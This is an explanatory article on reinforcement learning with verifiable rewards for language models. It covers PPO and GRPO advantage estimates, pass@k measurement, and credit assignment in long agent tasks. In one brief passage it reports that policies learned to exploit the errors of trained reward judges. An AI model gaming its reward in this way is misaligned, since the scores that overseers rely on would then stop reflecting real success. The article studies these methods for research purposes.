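# Outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning in language models: how it assigns credit and whether it adds new abilities

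## What is trained, and what counts as success?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a task, the program scores each complete attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR to train models to solve mathematics problems, write software and operate tools such as search engines.

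The score usually comes once, at the end of an attempt that can contain thousands of words and dozens of actions. Working out which of them earned the score is called credit assignment. Researchers also disagree about whether the training gives the model new solutions or mostly makes it find its old ones more reliably, since the model learns from its own attempts. Most controlled experiments on both questions use open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and their results do not set a limit for the strongest systems of late 2026.

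### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the cycle repeats. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given state. A language model fits this description if the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far and the action is the next token, which is how Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, sets up the problem. The probability of a whole response is then a product with one factor per token:

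π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Here x is the prompt, y the response and L its length in tokens. The procedure draws tokens at random, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different responses, and one may be right while the other is wrong. Training changes the parameters the model uses to compute its probabilities, to raise the average score over prompts and responses. Many versions also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model.

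### A mathematics problem, from prompt to score

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a simple form of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A fixed template instructs the model to reason first and answer afterwards, with a pair of markers around each part. One of the example questions asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. An intermediate version of the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero squares both sides, reaches an equation of the fourth degree, breaks off with the words "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation. (There is one real solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.)

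For problems of this kind, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program called a verifier can find it and compare it with the known answer. The verifier checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, so the fresh start in the example does not by itself raise or lower the reward. A trajectory is the complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer. DeepSeek sampled 16 trajectories for each question, with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later in the run.

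Verifiers differ by task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) distinguishes those that match a known answer, execute code, or check constraints such as output format. A verifier can be very crude. For a set of school mathematics problems, the one in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared the last number in the response with the label. A correct response earned a reward of 10, and any other response earned 0. DeepSeek added a second reward component, weighted equally with correctness, for using the markers properly.

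All of these are outcome rewards, which give the whole trajectory one score at its end. A process reward scores an intermediate step. In the example above, process rewards could score the first squaring and the later restart separately. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds and noted that an outcome reward alone may not be enough to guide a model through complex mathematics. However, a process reward requires judging a half-finished solution, often with another trained model, whereas an outcome reward needs only the stored answer. DeepSeek avoided trained judges for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit the judges' errors in large training runs.

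### A task with a search tool

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. One question was "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The trained 7-billion-parameter model responded as follows.

1. It writes a search query for information about the fragrance. The surrounding software detects the marker that closes the query, pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the result into the text. The inserted passage names Britney Spears.
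2. The model searches for her birthplace, and the next passage gives McComb, Mississippi.
3. It searches for the location of McComb and gets an encyclopedia entry on the town.
4. It writes "McComb, Mississippi" between the answer markers. The verifier finds an exact match with the stored answer and returns a score of 1.

A turn is one message from the model and the environment's response to it. The environment is everything outside the model that reacts to it, in this case the search engine and the software around it. For comparison, Jin and colleagues trained a model on the same data without search. It guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

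Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the difference from the mathematics problem in formal terms. They treat a single response as a decision problem with one step, in which the model sees the prompt, answers, and the episode ends. In an agent task the environment changes over many steps, partly in response to the model and partly by chance, and the model sees only some of it. (The same mathematics response is one action in this account and thousands of actions in the token-by-token account above. How finely to cut a trajectory is a choice, and methods of credit assignment differ on it.)

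The retrieved passages belong to the trajectory, since the model reads them and its later messages depend on them. But the model did not choose their words. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability shows the division:

log P(trajectory) = Σ log π(message in turn t | text so far) + Σ log P(reply in turn t | message and state of the environment)

Only the first sum depends on the model's parameters, so training can change only that sum. The model influences the replies indirectly, because a better query retrieves a better passage.

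If training ignored this distinction, it would treat a retrieved Wikipedia passage as the model's own writing, and would make the model more or less likely to produce such passages depending on whether the final answer was right. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, leaving them out of the quantity that training optimises. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the average score over seven question-answering datasets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. *R1-Searcher* (2025) describes another search-trained system that uses the same method.

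In outcome-rewarded training, success means that the verifier accepts the final answer, so the useful and useless parts of such a trajectory are rewarded alike. The third search in the fragrance example added nothing the answer needed, although Jin and colleagues interpret it as the model checking its own conclusion. It receives the same score of 1 as the two searches that found the singer and her birthplace. A useful search can also score zero. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the model retrieved a passage describing the album as self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer", but the stored answer was "The Blue Album", so exact matching gives the trajectory a zero, even though the search was good and the answer is arguably correct.

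### How the method developed

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the main algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far a single update moves the policy. From 2022 developers used it to tune language models against a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In February 2024 Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the critic, the network PPO uses to predict the final reward, and instead compares several attempts at the same question. Their rewards still came from a trained model. The name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) dates from November 2024, when Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a checking function. They acknowledged that others had already trained models with rewards based on matching answers in mathematics and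 on the results of running code. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reported that this approach raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model had no supervised training on worked solutions before the reinforcement learning began. Training on multi-turn agent tasks had started in early 2024 and expanded quickly in 2025. By the end of July 2026 Zhang had listed 56 methods for assigning credit in language models, 31 of them for agent tasks or a mixture of settings.

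### Counting successes over many attempts

To tell whether RLVR added anything, one has to compare the trained model with its base model, meaning the model as it stood before that RLVR run. Base models differ in what training they have already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use base models that had only been pretrained for the mathematics experiments. For programming, they use models that had been tuned further, because training directly from a pretrained model was unstable. One of these had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. A finding that RLVR added little to such a model does not show what the earlier stages contributed.

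One attempt per problem is a poor basis for the comparison, since a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a model called Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each, without further training.

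The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts and note whether any succeeded, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k attempts out of n, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, and C(n − c, k) of those selections contain only failures. The share of selections with at least one success is the estimate:

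pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose that a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 succeed. Of the C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, C(6, 4) = 15 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. This formula, from Chen and colleagues, is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right value on average over repeated experiments. They show that a simpler calculation, which uses the observed success rate of 2/8 to get 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, or 0.68, is too low on average. The result for a benchmark is the average of the estimates over all problems. At a large, stated k, this average is the model's coverage, the share of problems that it solves at least once.

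The formula requires independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set n to the number of test cases for one program instead of the number of attempts. Results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because varied attempts help when only one needs to succeed. A comparison at one fixed temperature can therefore favour one model over another.

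A high pass@k also does not mean that a user would receive the right answer. As Chen and colleagues note, it corresponds to letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of the k attempts. A further tuned version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems, but selecting the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token yielded a correct program for only 44.5%. In mathematics, where the verifier checks only the final answer, more attempts also raise the chance that one is correct by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read samples of the reasoning by hand. They consider unit tests much harder to pass by luck.

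### Sharpening and expansion

Pass@k can make the dispute over what training adds more precise. Sharpening means moving probability towards successful behaviour that the base model already produces at a practical rate. Expansion means making problems solvable within a stated number of attempts when the base model does not solve them within that number. Neither term has a definite meaning unless the number of attempts, called the sampling budget, is specified.

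Whether a gain counts as sharpening or expansion depends on how many attempts the base model is given. In a hypothetical example, the base model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in one attempt out of 100,000, and after training it solves each in half of its attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve A at least once, so the gain on A is sharpening. It would have about a 1% chance of solving B, so the gain on B looks like expansion. With a million attempts, it would almost certainly solve B too, and the gain on B would also count as sharpening. With only one attempt per problem, the base model would nearly always fail A, and the gain on A would be mistaken for a new ability.

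No experiment can remove this dependence by finding problems that the base model could never solve. A language model gives every token some probability, unless the sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones. Yue and colleagues point out that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually spell out a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. They regard 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic. If a model fails all of 1,000 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about one success in every 330 attempts.

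## How do PPO and GRPO turn one score into an update for every token?

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. They estimate how the average reward would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and move the parameters in the direction that raises it. The verifier is an ordinary program whose score cannot be differentiated with respect to those parameters, but the only derivatives these methods need are those of the model's own probabilities.

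### From a score to a gradient

For a prompt x, the average reward J is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability:

J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y)

The reward R(y) of a given response does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change when the parameters do. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to every parameter, this gives ∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y | x). No computer can add up all possible responses. But the derivative of a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π / π, allows ∇π to be replaced by π ∇log π, and the sum becomes an average over responses drawn from the model:

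∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

E stands for that average, which training estimates from a batch of samples. The probability of a response is a product with one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

∇J = E[ R(y) × Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ]

Each term in the sum is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely in its context. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting (shrinking a reward according to how late it arrives), the same number R(y) multiplies every term. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the update makes every token in a successful response more likely, and a failed response has no direct effect.

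This basic rule, known as REINFORCE, can distinguish a useless token in a successful response from the decisive one only by averaging over many responses.

### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose a verifier gave 11 points for a good response and 10 for a bad one. REINFORCE would push hard to make both more likely, and the small difference between the pushes would show only after many samples. Subtracting 10.5 from each score changes the pushes to +0.5 and −0.5. The subtracted number is called a baseline.

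The subtraction does not change the gradient on average. In an appendix, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the short proof. For a baseline B, the extra term at one token, averaged over the tokens the model might have chosen there, is

B × Σ π(y_t) ∇log π(y_t) = B × Σ ∇π(y_t) = B × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. B may depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, but not on the token y_t itself.

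What a good baseline does change is the variance, meaning how much the estimate fluctuates from sample to sample. Take a toy policy with a single parameter, the log-odds of success, and a success rate of 25%. The true gradient is 0.1875. An estimate from one sample has a variance of 0.105 without a baseline and 0.047 with a baseline of 0.25, the average reward. (The gain is not automatic. In the same toy policy, at success rates above two thirds, the average reward is a worse baseline than zero.)

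The usual choice is the policy's expected reward from the current point onwards. A token's advantage is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward before. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that weighting actions by their true advantages gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantages are unknown, and PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate them.

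### PPO: a clipped update and a critic

Generating long responses is expensive, so PPO makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ_t between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

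Here Â_t is the estimated advantage, and the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.5 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.6 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.4 if its advantage is negative. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided, so a token whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient and can move back. On seven simulated robot tasks in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the average normalised score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

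Clipping limits the size of the change. The division of credit depends on Â_t, which PPO computes from the critic's predictions of the final reward. V(s_t) is the prediction from the prompt and the tokens so far, and the critic's training reduces its squared error. Generalised advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, combines the predictions as follows:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

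Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The reward r_t is zero at every token except the last. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards, and a higher λ makes the estimate depend less on the critic's next prediction and more on the actual outcome. With γ = 1, each δ_t before the last token is the change in the critic's predicted reward when the model adds that token. The last δ is the actual reward minus the critic's last prediction.

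The following table works through a hypothetical response of four tokens that earns a reward of 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 (equal to δ) | 0.00 | +0.50 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

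The bottom row has a simple form. When γ and λ are both 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel:

Â_t = [V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_{t+2}) − V(s_{t+1})] + … + [R − V(s_L)] = R − V(s_t)

A token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. That reward is the same for the whole response, so any difference between tokens' advantages comes from the critic's predictions.

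Even with an informative critic, this setting does not single out the token that helped. Token 1 did not change the critic's prediction but gets the same +0.70 as token 2, and token 3 gets a positive advantage although the prediction fell after it. Training has to correct the credit for token 1 through other responses in which the model wrote it and then failed. Setting λ = 0 isolates token 2, but the advantages then depend entirely on the critic's accuracy. Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 introduces no bias however poor the critic is, but has high variance, while a lower λ reduces the variance and adds bias whenever the critic is wrong.

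Long responses are a further reason to prefer λ = 1. With a smaller value, the final reward reaches a token n places before the end with a weight of only λⁿ, which is about 0.006 for λ = 0.95 and n = 100. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, describes two remedies: VC-PPO uses different values of λ for the policy and the critic, and VAPO adjusts λ to the length of the response. Other papers set both parameters to 1, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) for reasoning problems and *ChatR1* (2025) for conversations with a search tool.

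### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same prompt

A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so training and storing it takes a lot of compute and memory. Shao and colleagues add that it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO replaces the critic with a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The trainer then holds at most two copies of the model in memory, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs three (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). GRPO instead uses more compute for sampling, and Shao and colleagues drew 64 responses per question to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

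The advantage of response i is its reward, minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Â_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Every token of response i gets this value. GRPO inserts it into PPO's clipped objective, averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, and subtracts a KL penalty. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so all their ratios were 1 and the clipping never took effect. Many later systems drop the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty kept the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, which is not a concern when a rule checks the answer.

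If 2 of the 8 responses in a group succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Every token of a success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and every token of a failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Rewards of 10 and 0, or of 1 and −1, would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

In the search task about the singer's birthplace, the unnecessary third search would get +1.73, the same as the two searches that found the answer. Zhang says this uniform treatment is a crude approximation but works for shorter trajectories. It works because responses are compared with each other. Ignoring the averaging over each response's tokens, if all 8 responses opened with the same sentence, the pushes on that sentence would add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. A step that occurred in both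 successes and in 2 of the 6 failures would get a net push of about +2.3. Steps that are more common in successes than in failures therefore get credit, whether or not they caused the success.

### What the weights mean for easy and hard prompts

The same calculation works for any success rate. If a fraction p of the responses succeeds, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). As Mroueh shows, the advantages are then

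success: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

failure: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

On a hard prompt, the rare success gets a large positive weight and each of the many failures a small negative one. On an easy prompt the rare failure gets the large weight. (Mroueh goes on to derive from these weights how the success rate evolves over repeated rounds of training.)

A large weight on one response does not mean a large update for the prompt, since there are few such responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the total. If k of the G responses succeed, the update for that prompt is exactly

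(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures)

The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. The result holds for 0/1 rewards and for the first update on a batch, and it leaves out the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens.

| Successes out of 8 | Weight on each success | Weight on each failure | Factor on the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
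| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none | 0 |

### Groups without signal

In the last row of the table, all the responses have the same reward, so each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the gradient apart from any KL penalty. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing in that round from a prompt on which every attempt fails. By contrast, if a critic predicted a reward of 0.1, each failure would get an advantage of about −0.1. That would discourage the failed attempts, but it would not point towards a correct one.

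Groups in which every response gets the same score are common. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the probability that all G responses are correct or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of 8, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with public success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. With groups of 8, 44% of the groups would give no signal, and even with groups of 64, 17% would give none. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%.

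*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this through dynamic sampling. The trainer keeps sampling new prompts and discards every group that is all right or all wrong, until the batch contains only mixed groups. This keeps batches from becoming smaller and noisier late in training, when the model solves more and more prompts on every attempt. However, the model learns nothing from the discarded prompts, including those it cannot yet solve. Dynamic sampling also requires more sampling, which *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about, but *DAPO* found that its run with dynamic sampling still reached the same performance sooner.

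The team trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with 16 responses per prompt and added its changes to GRPO one after another. The score on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, rose as follows.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for approaching the length limit | 41 |
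| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but the order in which the changes were added may have affected the size of each gain, and the only test was one small competition. The first and third changes address faulty rewards, because scoring a truncated response as a failure can penalise sound reasoning for being long. The second change concerns rare tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, whereas one with a probability of 0.9 has no effective upper limit. The team raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and kept the lower one unchanged, which kept the responses more varied.

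### Length and difficulty biases

The "equal weight for every token" in the table addresses a side effect of GRPO's averaging. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token of a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty when the answer is longer. In the group with 2 successes, each token gets a push of −0.58/1,000 in a failure of 1,000 tokens and a tenth of that in a failure of 10,000 tokens. Training therefore favours longer responses among failures and shorter ones among successes.

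Liu and colleagues identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of the length of each response. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made incorrect responses substantially shorter, without loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses also grew longer during training, which many readers took as a sign that it was learning to reason better. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may account for part of that growth, though they acknowledge that wrong answers may also be long because the questions are hard. All five open-source PPO implementations that they examined also divided by response length, so the bias is not limited to GRPO.

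DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token counts equally in a long response and a short one.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. Liu and colleagues object that the division gives too much weight to questions with a low standard deviation, which are the very easy and very hard ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says GRPO responds most strongly to prompts that are almost decided, such as a group split 7 to 1. This is true of the one odd response, which has a weight of 2.65, but the group's update as a whole is smaller than that of an evenly split group. The division only narrows the gap between them. Without it, a group's update scales with the square of the standard deviation, so an even split counts 2.3 times as much as a 7-to-1 split, compared with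 1.5 times when the division is kept.

Whether this division is a defect depends on the goal. Bay and Yearick show that training without it maximises the average success rate. With the division and large groups, training maximises a transformed success rate, 2 arcsin √p, in which a gain from 5% to 6% counts more than a gain from 50% to 51%. That may help on hard problems. They simulated 6,000 prompts, using a single parameter for each prompt in place of a language model. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Some of the gap may come from step size, because removing the division makes every update smaller.

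Neither version estimates the success rate of a hard prompt accurately from a small group. If the true rate is 5%, a group of 8 gives a signal only when it contains at least one success, which makes its measured rate at least 12.5%. Each success then gets a weight of at most 2.65, while the true rate would give it √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that in mixed groups, correct responses to hard prompts get too little advantage on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this.

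RLOO and REINFORCE++ also do without a critic. *Back to Basics* (2024) adapted RLOO to language models. Its baseline is the mean reward of the other responses in the group, which gives Dr. GRPO's advantages multiplied by G/(G − 1). *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group. With a single outcome reward and no KL penalty, both methods give every token of a response the same advantage, as do Dr. GRPO and DAPO.

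## Why does one score say less as the task gets longer?

A trajectory can have anything from a few hundred tokens to a million. The table shows typical lengths from the survey by Zhang.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
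| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

If an agent fails a software task because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, GRPO penalizes the dozens of correct actions that follow as much as the mistake itself. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long agent tasks and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single score at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

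A single score becomes less informative as a task gets longer for three reasons. The update gets noisier because more decisions share the score. Successes become rarer because more things have to go right. And it may be impossible to tell from the data what an action contributed, which statisticians call an identification problem. Sampling more trajectories reduces the noise, but it is an inefficient way to deal with rare successes and sometimes can't solve the identification problem at all.

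### Noise from the other decisions

In a toy task with T yes-or-no decisions, only the first decision matters. The task succeeds if it is "yes" and fails if it is "no". The policy chooses "yes" with probability 1/2 at each decision and has a separate parameter for each, the log-odds of "yes". With a baseline of 1/2, the advantage is +1/2 after a success and −1/2 after a failure. Each parameter's gradient estimate is the advantage multiplied by +1/2 if its decision was "yes" and by −1/2 if it was "no".

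The two signs always agree for the first decision, so every trajectory pushes its parameter by +1/4, in the right direction. The signs agree half the time for each of the other decisions, so the push is +1/4 or −1/4 at random. These random pushes average to zero, but each has a variance of 1/16, which adds up to (T − 1)/16. Averaging the noise down to the size of the useful push takes 49 trajectories for a task with 50 decisions and 499 for one with 500.

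Zhang gives a general version of this argument, in which the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of actions times the variance of the reward. By that estimate, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a one-turn task. Zhang cautions later in the survey that no such multiplier depends on the length of the task alone.

The qualification is needed because the toy task treats every decision as a coin flip and gives each one its own parameter. If the probability of "yes" is 0.99 instead of 0.5, the factor that multiplies the advantage has a variance of 0.0099 instead of 0.25, so the decision adds about 1/25 as much noise. A long stretch of predictable code therefore adds less noise than its length suggests. A language model's decisions also share the same parameters, so their pushes on those parameters can cancel or reinforce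 each other.

### At most one bit per trajectory

Another way to see the problem is to count information. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit, and less if one result is much more likely than the other. At a success rate of p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This limit, H(p), is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.29 bits at p = 0.05 and 0.05 bits at p = 0.005. *STRIDE* (2026) applies it to reasoning, where the reward cannot convey more than H(p) bits about which steps were right, and solutions with quite different errors all receive the same zero. The limit does not depend on the length of the attempt. In one SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites, agents used about 131,000 tokens per attempt, and each attempt returned at most one bit, the same maximum as for a 500-token school mathematics problem.

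The blog post *bits per sample* splits training efficiency into two factors, samples per unit of computing and bits per sample. Longer tasks reduce samples per unit of computing because each attempt takes more computing. They also reduce bits per sample if most attempts fail.

In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. It calculated that the rewards held at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt, and that those for the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training held at most 5.3 million. The researchers therefore expected that training very few parameters would be enough. They tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additional matrices. With only about 3 million trainable parameters, LoRA did as well on mathematics as training all 8 billion. This fits the one-bit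 argument but does not measure how much information the training used.

A model can learn a lot from the few bits in an outcome reward. Supervised training gets a signal from every token, but *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of this signal concerns words that don't affect whether the task succeeds, while every bit of an outcome reward concerns success. This could explain why reinforcement learning sometimes produces strong gains within ten steps, and why supervised training on a model's own successful attempts is, according to the essay, less effective. The author calls this explanation speculative. Even if it is correct, the limit on information remains, because a few bits are enough only when the base model is already close to the required behaviour, and they could not teach a model language from scratch.

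### Rare successes

Suppose an agent task takes 50 turns, all of which must go right, and each turn independently goes right with probability 0.9. The agent then succeeds in 0.9⁵⁰ of its attempts, or about 0.5%. GRPO gets no signal from a group of 8 attempts if they all fail, which happens with probability (1 − 0.005)⁸, or about 96%.

| Turns | Success rate at 0.9 per turn | Groups of 8 with no success | Success rate at 0.99 per turn | Groups of 8 with no success |
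|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 90% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% | 82% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% | 61% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.98% | 37% | 3% |

The chance that a group contains a success rises only slowly with group size. With 50 turns and a 0.9 chance of success on each turn, 72% of groups of 64 attempts would still contain no success. A better way of dividing the outcome reward would not help groups without a success.

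Improvement is also hard to detect in a batch when success is rare. If training raises the success rate per turn from 0.90 to 0.91, the success rate for a 50-turn task rises only from 0.5% to 0.9%. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 per turn raises it from 36% to 61%. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) expresses this as a gradient. If all H steps must succeed, each with probability p, the task's success rate is p^H, and its derivative is H × p^(H−1). Rewarding each correct step would give a derivative of H, so rewarding only complete success multiplies the gradient by p^(H−1). For 100 steps at p = 0.95, that factor is about 0.006.

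The 50-turn example assumes the agent can't recover from a mistake. An agent that notices a failed command and tries again does not need every turn to go right, so its success rate falls more slowly as the number of turns grows.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even with unlimited attempts and frequent successes, a trajectory would record only what followed from the action the agent took, but credit also depends on what would have followed from another action. Zhang defines credit as the difference in expected reward between the chosen action and a stated alternative, from the same state and with the same rules for everything afterwards.

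The credit an action deserves depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the earlier search task about a singer's birthplace, the unnecessary third search deserves roughly no credit if the alternative was to answer immediately, but some credit if the alternative was a search that would have misled the model.

Zhang gives an unbiased way to measure how much the chosen action changes the expected reward compared with an alternative. The experimenter restores the exact state before the action, continues once with each option, repeats this many times, and averages the difference in reward. Both branches must use the same later policy, turn limit, verifier and treatment of randomness.

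In a mathematics problem, the text so far is nearly the whole state, though feeding it back into the model can add some noise because this does not reproduce the model's internal state exactly. An agent also changes things outside the text. It may have edited a file or used up its allowance of requests to a website, and a fair comparison has to undo those changes.

Without restoration, the data can leave even the sign of an action's effect unknown. Zhang proves this with a small example, which a hidden switch can illustrate. The switch is up or down with equal probability, and the recorded text is the same in both cases. The agent chooses action U whenever the switch is up and action D whenever it is down, and it always succeeds. At least two explanations fit this record:

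- U works in either position, and D works only when the switch is down. Always choosing U would succeed every time and always choosing D half the time, so the effect of U relative to D is +1/2.
- D works in either position, and U works only when the switch is up. The effect of U relative to D is then −1/2.

Both predict exactly the same text, actions and rewards. No method that uses only these can tell them apart, even with unlimited data.

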